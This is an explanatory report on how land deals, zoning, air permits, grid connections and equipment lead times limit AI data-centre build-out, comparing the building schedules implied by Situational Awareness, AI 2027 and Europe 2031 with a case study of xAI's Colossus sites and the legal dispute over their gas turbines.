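# How construction labour, permits and siting limit the timelines of AI scenarios

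## How a large AI data centre gets built, and where time is lost

An AI data centre is a group of buildings housing the computers that train and run AI systems, along with their electrical and cooling equipment. The industry measures a site's size by its electrical power, in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). One of the largest, OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will take a few thousand construction workers around two years to build, cost $32 billion for buildings and computing equipment, and need as much electricity as the city of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

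An AI scenario is a dated story of how AI might develop. For example, AI systems might do most software work by a certain year and most AI research two years later. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the leading models grows about fivefold a year, so a date for a new capability also implies a date by which the computers behind it must be running, in a finished building with live power. If a site takes four years from land purchase to first use, a scenario with a new campus running in 2028 requires someone to have bought the land by 2024.

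### The stages in order

The first step is a private deal between a developer and a landowner. In *The Rise of Data Centers*, a slide deck from the property firm JLL, Farney (2025) allows 30 days for a letter of intent, 60 to 90 days to negotiate the purchase agreement and at least 120 days for due diligence, when the buyer checks the site for problems. Steep slopes, poor soil or a flood plain mean extra testing and earthworks, according to *Site selection considerations for hyperscale data centers*, a guide from the law firm Reed Smith. Some approvals may be needed before the purchase can close, so the developer often starts on permits before it owns the land.

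The developer then goes to the local government, usually a city council or county board. If the existing zoning does not allow a data centre, the developer needs a rezoning, which changes the land's permitted uses. This can involve a special-use permit, a check against the local long-term plan and extra public hearings, according to AGC's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a guide from the American general contractors' association. Farney estimates that zoning approval takes 6 to 12 months and runs alongside due diligence and the utility's power study. A review of the detailed site plan follows, covering issues such as traffic, drainage and noise.

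States handle most environmental permitting. Even a site that draws all its power from the grid normally needs an air permit, because its backup diesel generators pollute when they run (Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses these permits to estimate a site's size). State and local agencies issue most air permits under programmes that must meet federal minimum standards, according to *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A site whose potential emissions exceed a legal threshold counts as a major source and faces a longer and sometimes costly review. *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* (Rives, 2026) reports that data centre developers often try to avoid this review by staying below the threshold, where a site counts as a minor source. A project that needs a federal agency's land, money or approval also needs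 a federal environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

The time needed to get an air permit varies widely. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that the Abilene campus got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. New Mexico's regulator initially gave itself about five months for a pair of gas plants, then needed longer. The *Data Center Construction Guide* from Giga Energy, an equipment vendor, gives 6 to 18 months for all permits and approvals, often overlapping with design.

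Developers can do some building while they wait for the air permit, and the rules on how much are loosening. EPA guidance of September 2025 let companies start on parts unrelated to emissions, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Issues Air Permit Guidance to Speed Data Center Projects* (2025). In May 2026 the agency proposed adding this to its regulations, naming utility lines, concrete pads and certain building shells, as Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* (2026) reported. EPA still listed the change as a proposal on 1 October 2026. Developers still need a permit before installing the generators. In July 2026 Georgia's regulators ordered the power company VoltaGrid to stop work beside a data centre in Covington, after residents sent in aerial photographs of gas generators being installed without one.

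Then there is the power agreement, and here the waits get long. The utility has to study whether the grid can carry the new load, plan upgrades, order equipment and build lines and substations. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, counts all of this as "time to power", from the developer's first connection request to the date the utility can deliver the contracted megawatts. It was 12 to 18 months in 2022. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* now puts the average wait above four years in primary markets, the places where data centres already cluster. Lovely cites the same outlook for a US national average of four years, which seems to stretch it, and a developer outside the crowded markets may well do better. Within those markets the spread is wide:

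- two to four years is common in core markets, on figures from the property firm CBRE in Area Development's *2026 Data Center Outlook*;
- seven years is the average for a 100-megawatt connection in Northern Virginia, according to Lovely;
- seven to ten years is the wait in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

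Some developers avoid the queue, at least for a while, by generating power on site. Farney allows 22 to 26 months for such "bridge" power.

Electrical equipment also has long lead times. A large site needs power transformers, which step down the voltage from the transmission line, and switchgear, the breakers and switches that control the current. Lead times averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 44 weeks for switchgear in a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie for the second quarter of 2025, cited in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. Fayyaz's *24+ Month Lead Times* (2026) puts the pre-pandemic wait for a large transformer at 7 to 14 months. According to Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026), lead times in May 2026 were still above 12 months for most power transformers and above 24 months for the largest. One broker who disputes that there is a shortage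 told Power Magazine that he could deliver a substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. His figure may be optimistic because he sells transformers, but it is close to Rystad's lower one.

Manufacturers decide who gets a factory slot, and buyers increasingly reserve one by paying in advance. The biggest cloud companies order equipment while they are still scoping a project, so they wait for equipment and permits at the same time. A newer developer that can't afford the deposits may have to wait for one and then the other.

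The developer and its general contractor control the next stage, the building shell. Lovely puts this stage at 18 to 24 months in most US markets. King & Spalding's *Building Data Centers* notes that crews can begin before the design is final if the contract covers both design and construction. They can also begin before the power agreement is firm, but Lovely warns contractors that they may then end up with a finished building that has no power.

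Electricians and mechanical crews then install the power distribution and cooling, and server racks and network cables follow. Epoch AI, which dates these steps from satellite images and permits, assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, and adds time if cooling or power equipment is still missing from the images. A site in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius took longer. In March 2025 its developer, DataOne, planned to deliver a first 50-megawatt building in four months, using prefabricated parts. The shell went up fast, but late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months, and then the electrical and cooling work was slow. In mid-December crews were still installing the second half of the chillers. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne completed the building in January or February 2026, after ten or eleven months, which they still consider very fast for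 the industry.

Commissioning is the last stage. Engineers test each system, then test the systems together under load, before the operator accepts the building. Epoch AI's 150 days run to the first sign of live load, so they include any testing done before then. A large campus is commissioned one building at a time, and one hall can be under test while the next has no roof. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a further year between first operation and full use, even for a 100-megawatt site.

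### The critical path

Because so many steps overlap, adding up their durations overstates how long a project takes. The finishing date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Any step off that chain has slack, and can slip by that much without delaying the project. In Farney's schedule, zoning takes 6 to 12 months, while the power study and design done at the same time take 12 to 18, so a rezoning could typically run six months late without delaying anything else.

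A hypothetical data centre will run on grid power, and the utility has promised a connection in month 48. The building takes 20 months, including fit-out. The project needs an air permit only for its backup generators, which take six months to install. The permit is expected in month 12, so the generators should be ready in month 18. If the permit comes six months late, the generators are ready in month 24, and the site still opens in month 48.

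The second project will run on its own gas turbines, which crews need 12 months to install once they have the permit. It should open in month 24. The same six-month delay moves the opening to month 30, and the finished building stands idle for ten months.

Delays on one project do not simply add up, either. If the building at the gas-powered site also runs six months late, it is ready in month 26, still before the turbines, and the site still opens in month 30. Had the permit come on time, the late building would have delayed the opening by two months. Similarly, halving a state's permit times would not make the first project open any earlier, because that project is waiting for a power line.

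Readers can infer little about lost computing power from a headline about a late permit or a crowded council meeting unless they know what else the site was waiting for.

### Why published durations differ

Published figures for how long a data centre takes range from about one year to more than four. Much of the gap comes from when people start counting. Knuhtsen and colleagues count from land purchase and say that delivery can take more than four years. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing becomes visible or local permits show that construction has begun, and its measured times range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The data firm Sightline Climate uses typical build times of 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Lovely's figure of 18 to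 24 months covers only the shell.

The Carnegie estimate falls in between. Phillips-Robins and colleagues measure the time from a project's announcement, or from the start of construction if they have no announcement date, to first operation. Using Epoch AI's data on large US sites, they found averages of 13 months for sites with on-site power and 25 months for sites on the grid. They raised these to 18 and 30 months, partly because connection queues are getting longer and partly because the database may over-represent unusually large and fast projects. Their headline figure of 24 months is the average of the two. It leaves out early work on land permits and planning. Adding Farney's three or four months of negotiation and 12 to 18 months of site planning brings the total to between three and four years, which is fairly close to the SemiAnalysis estimate.

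The end point also varies, because some companies call a site operational when it first draws power and others when the computers are running. The Carnegie paper reports that the first phase at Abilene took 13 months to get power and about 16 months to become operational, the latter by Epoch AI's estimate. The paper compares the 13 months with six years for a data centre in Mumbai, but it counts the Mumbai project from land purchase, so the difference is probably smaller than it looks.

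If a scenario's data centre site does not exist yet, the relevant figure is the time from land purchase. If crews are already clearing land, the shorter figures apply.

### What a year's delay costs

In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt US site $178 million over its life, out of a total value of roughly $10 billion. A one-year delay costs $543 million. That is more than the cost of doubling the price of electricity for the life of the site ($441 million) or losing typical state tax incentives ($338 million).

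The paper presents its conclusions as tentative, and its revenue estimates rest on guesses about what chip time will sell for. The estimated cost of delay depends little on those details, because the model mostly postpones income and discounts it at about 6 percent a year. At that rate, delaying $10 billion of income by one year reduces its present value by about $570 million. The true cost to an AI developer is probably higher, because the model prices computing at rental rates and leaves out the cost of releasing an AI model later than a competitor.

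On these figures, a company should be willing to pay double the usual US price for power if that opens the site a year sooner. Paying 10 to 15 percent up front to hold a place in the queue for on-site generating equipment is cheap by comparison, and Knuhtsen and colleagues hear that this is now standard practice.

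## What AI scenarios assume about building speed

Most AI scenarios forecast how much computing power AI companies will want, or how many chips factories can make, then convert that into gigawatts and consider the buildings last. *Situational Awareness*, *AI 2027* and *Europe 2031* include enough numbers to work out how much construction they need and by when.

### Situational Awareness

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, called it "strikingly plausible" that AI would match people at most mental work by 2027. The chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* covers the largest training clusters, the groups of linked computers that train a single model. The computing power used for such training had been growing about tenfold every two years, and he projected that trend forward from the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022. He measured clusters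 in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip at the time, and assumed that each would need one kilowatt.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

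These figures are for one cluster. For all AI worldwide, he guessed that power use would equal 5 percent of US electricity production in 2026 and 20 percent in 2028, or roughly 24 GW and 97 GW of continuous power.

The dates in Aschenbrenner's table come from the trend line, and he labelled the numbers as back-of-the-envelope. He wrote that a buyer might wait a year for chips and much longer for power, land, permits and buildings, and that power was already the binding constraint. But he didn't move any of the dates to allow for these delays. He argued that the US could build fast enough if it chose to.

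He argued that the shale fields around Pennsylvania were producing enough gas to run almost 150 GW of generators. A 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, and a rig drills about three a month, so 40 rigs would finish in ten months. Gas plants for the whole cluster would cost about $100 billion, and even the more efficient combined-cycle plants take only about two years to build. He called the remaining barriers "entirely self-made". He blamed companies' climate pledges and government regulation. He thought permitting, utility regulation, federal rules on transmission lines and NEPA review could turn a few years' work into a decade or more. He wanted exemptions from NEPA and the use of federal powers to open up land and rights of way. If companies still refused to burn gas, he thought broad deregulation would at least make very large solar, battery, geothermal and small nuclear projects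 possible.

Fuel was probably the easiest requirement to meet, though. Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate how long it would take to lay pipelines or get turbines delivered, and the chapter never mentions construction workers. Lead times for the largest gas turbines have since reached six years, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his forecasts that otherwise counts his view of power as a success. He now runs a multibillion-dollar hedge fund, and Fortune (2026) reported that its February filings showed large investments in power generation. He evidently believes that power is a bottleneck, but he also stands to profit if other investors come to agree.

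### AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, a fictional US company called OpenBrain develops superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Dean (2025) estimates in *Compute Forecast* how much computing power the scenario needs.

Dean starts with chip production, which he expects to be limited by advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Allowing for harder manufacturing, he expects chip output to grow 1.65-fold a year. Performance for a given chip size also improves about 1.35-fold a year, so the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 2.25-fold a year. He then multiplies this stock by the electricity needed per H100-equivalent, counting the whole data centre. That figure falls as chips become more efficient. The last column below is calculated by subtraction, and the other figures are Dean's.

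| Year | H100-equivalents made | Total stock | Watts per H100-equivalent | AI data-centre power | Added in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 million | 4 million | 1,300 | 5 GW | |
| 2024 | 5 million | 8.5 million | 1,000 | 9 GW | 4 GW |
| 2025 | 11 million | 18 million | 750 | 15 GW | 6 GW |
| 2026 | 25 million | 40 million | 700 | 29 GW | 14 GW |
| 2027 | 60 million | 100 million | 550 | 62 GW | 33 GW |

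In the 2027 row, Dean starts the year with 29 GW and adds 33 GW for the 60 million H100-equivalents made that year, at 550 watts each, for a total of 62 GW. The same calculation gives one to four gigawatts more than the table lists for earlier years, perhaps because old chips retire. Every chip made during 2027 is drawing power by the end of the year, so Dean in effect assumes that each one has a finished building with a live power connection.

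That assumption matters more when growth is this fast. If every chip were switched on six months late for lack of a building, about 42 GW would be running in December 2027, assuming steady percentage growth through the year.

Dean places about 50 GW of the 2027 total in the US and assigns about 10 GW to the leading company. He expects US generating capacity to grow from 1.28 to 1.35 terawatts and calculates that these figures are about 3.5 percent and 0.8 percent of it. A developer can't tell from these seemingly manageable percentages whether a utility has room for a particular site. Dean also doesn't explain who will build the extra 70 GW of generating capacity.

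The text of Dean's forecast does not account for building crews, permits, land, local consent or grid connections. The only labour it discusses is research labour, which AI systems increasingly supply. Dean includes buildings, cooling and power equipment only as part of total spending on AI data centres, which reaches $1 trillion in 2027, and does not estimate how long they take to build or install. After 2027, he expects growth to slow because of the supply of silicon wafers, which is another limit on chips.

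One passage in Dean's forecast implies a building schedule. Dean expects the leading company to build its own data centres from late 2026 and to own about 6 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027. At 550 watts per H100-equivalent, that is 3.3 GW in little more than a year. The company could perhaps manage this by taking over sites other developers had already started, but Dean doesn't discuss this.

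In the story, OpenBrain "is building the biggest datacenters the world has ever seen" in late 2025. A note describes "a network of datacenter campuses sprawled across the country", with 2 GW running and enough construction under way to at least double that through 2026. Doubling would bring the company to 4 GW, and the forecast puts it at 10 GW a year later. The story doesn't cover when work starts on the remaining capacity, or how much of it other companies build and rent out.

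Spreading the computers over many campuses makes the power easier to find. Aschenbrenner wrote in a footnote that 100 locations would be far easier to supply than one. But more campuses also mean more zoning votes, which neither scenario considers.

China's fictional build-out is even faster. In mid-2026 the government creates a development zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant for a giant data centre. The zone already has "the power capacity in place for what would be the largest centralized cluster", but the chips to fill it are at least a year away. By February 2027, about eight months after its creation, the zone is drawing 2 GW. Using an existing nuclear plant avoids the wait for a new one, and the scenario may assume that Beijing can overrule any local objection. It doesn't explain how the data centre is built so quickly.

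AI 2027 does allow for slow institutions outside construction. In the scenario, the US Defense Department is slow to adopt OpenBrain's AI because of bureaucracy and procurement rules. A note on why OpenBrain wants to stay friendly with the White House mentions help with "cutting red tape", but doesn't connect this with construction.

### Europe 2031

Daan Juijn and seven co-authors published *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe falling behind in AI, in June 2026. Its *Compute Forecast* (2026) combines two methods. For the world total, it starts from the *AI 2027* forecast and assumes slower growth, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The total rises from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. The 2026 figure is roughly twice what Dean had forecast, though the two may not count exactly the same things.

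For Europe, they compiled a database of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 MW, using press releases, trade publications and newspapers. It gives a total capacity of about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031. France has 37 percent of the 2031 capacity, and Norway and Germany have 9 percent each. Readers can check this kind of forecast site by site, unlike Dean's 62 GW.

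Juijn and colleagues assume developers will mostly build what they have announced, which is the weak point. They acknowledge that some projects may fail, but argue that the database also misses plans that aren't public yet, so the errors partly balance. This argument may be reasonable for 2031, because a project that starts in 2027 could still open in time. It is less convincing for 2027 or 2028, because a site that nobody has announced yet is unlikely to be running by then.

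The International Energy Agency (IEA) is more cautious about Europe. It puts the capacity in the project pipeline at around 130 percent of what is already installed, but expects installed capacity to grow by only 70 percent between 2024 and 2030, partly because of delays and crowded grids. These figures cover all data centres, not only those for AI, and some of the pipeline may open after 2030. Still, if the same proportion of the 19 GW that *Europe 2031* adds were built in time, the total for 2031 would be about 12 GW instead of 21.

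Location could narrow that gap. A new grid connection in Europe's established hubs takes 7 to 10 years on average, and up to 13 for some projects, according to The Star's *Poor grid planning could shift Europe's data centre geography, report says* (2025). The article describes France as the exception, with a relatively unconstrained grid. France also has the largest share of the *Europe 2031* list.

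Juijn and colleagues also argue that more data centres in Europe would probably not raise the world total of computing power, because chip makers already produce almost as much as they can and will ship the chips wherever there is a buyer. By the same reasoning, a late data centre in Frankfurt reduces Europe's computing power but not the world's. This holds only while other regions have spare buildings with power, because if sites are late everywhere at once, there is nowhere to install the chips.

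One scenario has an alternative ending in which Europe takes AI more seriously. In that ending, if Europe decided in 2026 to host a larger share of capacity, most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 or 2031. That lead time of four or five years is close to the average wait for grid power in crowded US markets. The scenario applies it to the sites Europe might add, but does not use it to discount the announced ones.

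### Dean's later view

Dean returned to the subject later in 2025 in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and this time discussed construction in some detail. Dean and Patel (2025) estimate that a new site of a gigawatt or more takes about two years to build, not counting any time spent debugging a new generation of chips. In their example, the largest cloud companies plan for 30 percent annual growth in spending and then find that they want 40 percent. The companies would be 20 GW short by 2030, and Dean and Patel aren't sure that ordinary companies could close such a gap in time.

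If a site takes two years to build, work on the sites that open in December 2027 in *AI 2027* had to begin by the end of 2025. Developers would have needed to start about 33 GW of projects in roughly a year, equal to 27 or 28 campuses the size of Abilene.

Dean and Patel are nevertheless fairly optimistic, because they expect supply to respond to price. Their main example is the gas turbine. The three largest manufacturers expect to earn about $100 billion over five years from turbines with about 100 GW of generating capacity. These companies expanded in the early 2000s, were left with far too much factory capacity when demand collapsed, and are now reluctant to build factories that need decades of orders to pay off. But power generation is only about 7 percent of a data centre's cost. If the cloud companies paid double, the extra $100 billion would cover the manufacturers' entire investment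 budgets for 20 years at current rates, and generation would still be only about 14 percent of the cost. Dean and Patel think most other components are similar.

The calculation shows that buyers could afford to pay for new turbine factories, but not how soon those factories would produce anything. A manufacturer has to be persuaded, then has to build the factory and train workers, so an order placed in 2026 may do little for a site that should open in 2027. A higher price can also just move one buyer ahead of another, which is worth a lot to that buyer but doesn't increase the supply of turbines.

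They are less confident about labour. Extrapolating from the workforce at Abilene, they suspect labour may be the most acute shortage, though they expect large salary offers to ease it for the next few years. They would also like to move work off site and into factories, which would make complete computing halls with the racks, cooling and power equipment already installed. The current method takes about 18 months on site.

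They also offer a partial solution to the wait for grid power, citing a Duke study which found that US grids could take on another 76 GW if data centres agreed to cut their use for about 22 hours a year. But in the more bullish AI scenarios, this would cover growth only from 2026 to 2028.

### Can a forecaster leave construction out?

The computing power in use at any moment depends on how many chips companies have or how many they have powered space for, whichever is smaller. A forecaster can safely ignore powered space if there is always enough for more chips than companies have, and there are decent reasons to expect that.

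Dean and Patel put chips at 60 to 70 percent of a data centre's cost and expect them to lose their value within about three years, whereas a building lasts for 12 to 20. Leaving a building empty therefore wastes much less money than leaving chips idle, so a sensible company would start its buildings early. Delay is also expensive, as the Carnegie model showed, and SemiAnalysis puts the revenue from an AI cloud at $10–12 billion per gigawatt per year. Elon Musk's company xAI paid for speed in Memphis by renting portable gas generators, which cost far more to run per unit of electricity than a large power plant, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. The biggest sites go up quickly, in under two years according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

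Chips are also easier to forecast because a few companies make nearly all of the advanced processors and memory, and they announce their expansion plans. Permits and grid connections depend on hundreds of local authorities and utilities, and a forecaster in April 2025 had little data on how these would behave. Leaving permits and grid connections out may have been better than inventing a number, provided readers treat the forecast as an upper limit.

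But the argument that companies will start their buildings early assumes they can predict two or more years ahead how many chips they will want, and they have predicted this poorly. Dean and Patel themselves observe that cloud companies and AI developers have repeatedly wanted more computing power than they had planned for. Aschenbrenner, who was at least as bullish as Dean, thought sites took much longer to secure than chips.

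By 2026, industry analysts also expected widespread delays. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) reports that only 50 to 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years should open on time. Ansar, Lezak and Wolf (2026), in *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout*, describe the build-out as halting and the predicted construction boom as possibly over-hyped and behind schedule. Goldman Sachs still expects US data centres' demand for power to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. Total capacity can grow very fast even if developers miss many deadlines, so frequent delays don't by themselves refute a scenario. But they do make a forecast look too optimistic if it assumes data centres will be ready as soon as the chips are.

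Money can overcome shortages more easily for one company than for the whole industry. A company in OpenBrain's position could outbid its rivals for turbines, transformers and electricians, and might well get its 10 GW while they waited. The rivals can't all do the same, so the world total of 62 GW depends on suppliers producing more by 2027. Progress in the scenario depends mostly on OpenBrain's own computers, so much of the plot could still hold even if the world total is far too high.

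## xAI's Colossus sites: a fast build on gas turbines

xAI is the usual example for people who think enough money and urgency can shorten any lead time. In 2024 the company, now part of Musk's SpaceX, turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a working cluster of 100,000 AI chips in about four months. It then built a much larger site nearby, Colossus 2, and powered it with gas turbines that had no air permit.

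### Colossus 1

Musk announced in early September 2024 that the first cluster was online and that the work had taken 122 days, which puts the start in early May. Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with this. They have the site's IT power, the electricity that reaches its computers, rising from 35 MW on 11 August to 139 MW on 2 September. The September figure is about 1.4 kilowatts for each of the 100,000 chips.

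The 122 days cover converting a building and installing the computers. They don't include the full grid connection. xAI had taken over a closed Electrolux appliance factory, so it avoided the 18 to 24 months that a new shell usually takes. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public power producer, approved a 150 MW supply in November 2024, and a new substation began delivering it in May 2025. In the meantime, xAI ran the cluster largely on gas turbines brought in on truck trailers. Without them, most of the chips would probably have sat idle for about eight months.

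xAI mostly skipped or postponed the slow stages. The stage it did complete, fitting out a finished building, was quick but not extraordinarily so. Epoch AI usually allows 150 days for this, though few sites start with 139 MW.

xAI gives 92 days for doubling the cluster to 200,000 chips. Epoch AI dates the doubled capacity to 17 February 2025, 168 days after its September estimate. Either the company started counting some time after the first phase ended, or Epoch AI's date is late. The site has since grown to about 340 MW, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a rival AI developer, as its user.

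### Colossus 2

For Colossus 2, xAI again started with an existing building, buying a warehouse in Memphis in March 2025. The site is a few hundred metres from the Mississippi border, and in July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought a former Duke Energy site across the border in Southaven for the generators. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026) point out in the SemiAnalysis analysis *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that this moved air permitting from the Tennessee county that had handled Colossus 1 to the state of Mississippi.

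| Milestone | Musk's date | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| First power | "a few weeks" after 22 July 2025 | 239 MW by 19 October 2025 |
| 1 GW | January 2026 | 946 MW on 15 June 2026 |
| 1.5 GW | April 2026 | 1,531 MW, expected in February 2027 |

Colossus 2 got its first power about seven months after xAI bought the warehouse, roughly when Musk had said it would, but the full gigawatt was late. In January 2026 Musk called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster, but Epoch AI estimated its power that month at 239 MW. He may have been counting something other than IT power, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The turbines in Southaven could generate about 495 MW at the time.

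The latest estimate, 946 MW, leaves out cooling and other equipment. If these add at least 6 percent, the facility was drawing more than a gigawatt by mid-June 2026, five months after Musk's date and 15 months after the purchase. It was then the largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's records, and although it missed Musk's date, it was built faster than nearly all others.

### Did the turbines need a permit?

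A gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year must normally go through the longer major-source review. xAI maintained that its trailer-mounted turbines needed no air permit if they stayed for less than a year.

The dispute began in Memphis, where the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a non-profit law firm, says xAI installed at least 35 turbines at the Colossus site without permits, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). In July 2025 Shelby County issued a permit for 15 turbines and required catalytic equipment to remove most of their nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. The NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, and a local group appealed. In December the county's air board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to *Wiki/Primary documents*, an unsigned timeline of the dispute.

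The process moved faster in Mississippi. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) reconstructs it from public records. On 25 July 2025 xAI told the state's environmental regulator that it planned to install temporary turbines in Southaven. The regulator replied four days later, in a two-paragraph letter, that the turbines were exempt because they were "mobile" (each would stay on a trailer) and "temporary" (each would stay for less than 12 months). Construction had begun by 1 August. There were 18 turbines by the end of August, 27 by December and 33 by mid-April 2026.

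In August 2025 xAI's subsidiary also applied for a permit for a permanent plant with different turbines. In March 2026 the state granted the permit, which covers 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 GW. xAI expects to finish the plant early in 2027, according to court documents cited in Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*.

If xAI had waited for the March permit and then installed turbines at the same pace, first power would have come in roughly May 2026 instead of October 2025. That would have been 14 or 15 months after the warehouse purchase, close to the 13-month average that Phillips-Robins and colleagues found for large US sites with on-site power. So the exemption may account for most of Colossus 2's lead over other sites of this kind, although xAI might have applied earlier if it had known it would have to wait.

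EPA undercut the exemption in January 2026, when it wrote in a rule on emissions from new gas turbines that it had historically regulated even portable turbines as stationary sources. Federal rules define a mobile source as a vehicle or a "nonroad engine", such as a portable generator on a building site. But an engine can't qualify as nonroad if a federal emission standard for stationary equipment applies to it. Such a standard covers turbines that burn fuel above a fairly low rate, and xAI's turbines burn it well above that rate.

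xAI kept expanding anyway. By June 2026 it had 57 turbines in Southaven, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). On 30 July, with the 12 months running out and the permanent plant unfinished, Mississippi agreed a retirement schedule that lets 13 turbines run past the original deadline, three of them by up to five months, as News From The States reported. The state had made the exemption depend on the turbines being temporary, and then relaxed that condition.

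### The lawsuit

The NAACP and its Mississippi conference sued xAI and its subsidiary in federal court in April 2026. SELC and another environmental law group, Earthjustice, represent them. The plaintiffs want the court to declare that xAI broke the Clean Air Act, stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties. In May they also asked for an injunction to stop the turbines while the case continues.

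The federal government sided with xAI. With support from a Pentagon declaration, the Justice Department asked in June to join the case and have it dismissed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the government join but refused to let it end the suit. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to rule that the government has the power to end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

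On 30 October Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, ruling that the turbines are not mobile sources and that citizens' groups may bring such suits (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). This removes xAI's main legal defence, but Brown has not yet ruled on whether the company broke the law, and neither October ruling requires it to switch anything off. In late November, the 30 October decision was still the latest on Earthjustice's page about the case, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

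The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. A violation lasting a year would cost $45 million, or about $1.2 billion if the court counted each of the first 27 turbines separately. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost $543 million for a 100 MW site, and Colossus 2 is several times that size. A company that considered only the money might well run the turbines and pay the fine, so an order to stop is probably the bigger threat.

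### The company's case and the residents' case

xAI has a reasonable complaint about fairness. It told the state regulator what it planned and got a written answer before it installed anything. Brown accepted that the regulator had given xAI its view, but held that the court was not bound by it. xAI's reliance on the letter may still count in its favour if the court comes to set penalties. Mississippi has also defended the turbines, arguing that the suit threatens its ability to regulate, as Hardiman reported in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*.

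The company's other main argument is that an abrupt loss of power would largely stop its chatbot Grok and disrupt other AI services, according to the filing summarised in MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026). In October it told an appeals court that the US military relies on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict. Governor Tate Reeves also warned that stopping the turbines would pose a national security risk, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). These arguments support a gradual shutdown or a quick permit, but they have little bearing on whether xAI needed a permit. The dependence they describe also grew partly because xAI built without one.

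The residents' case rests on pollution, noise and the lack of a say. Some NAACP members live less than a mile from the plant, including a couple who have both survived cancer and have heart conditions. The American Lung Association gives an F for ozone to both DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, and neighbouring Shelby County. The NAACP's engineer calculated that the 27 turbines could emit 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and the later 33 could emit 2,508 tons. The area's next-largest industrial source emitted 743 tons in its most recent reporting year. The turbine figures assume that every unit runs at full capacity all year, so actual emissions were presumably lower. Only the 14 smallest of the 33 turbines had suitable controls for smog-forming pollution.

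The permanent plant gives a better idea of what the missing permit meant for the neighbours. xAI's subsidiary expects the plant's 1.2 GW of turbines to emit about 425 tons a year. Per megawatt, that is about a tenth of the potential pollution from the first 27 temporary turbines.

The residents' argument that the turbines are not "mobile" is hard to rebut. One of the models weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is almost 100 feet long, and xAI set the turbines on concrete pads and connected them to gas, water and power lines. A permit would have required public comment before construction. The temporary plant had already been running for months when the state held its hearing on the permanent one in February 2026. Residents have also complained of constant humming, and some have brought a proposed class action over the noise, which Law360 covers in *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's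 'Intrusive' Noises*.

### How far can others copy it?

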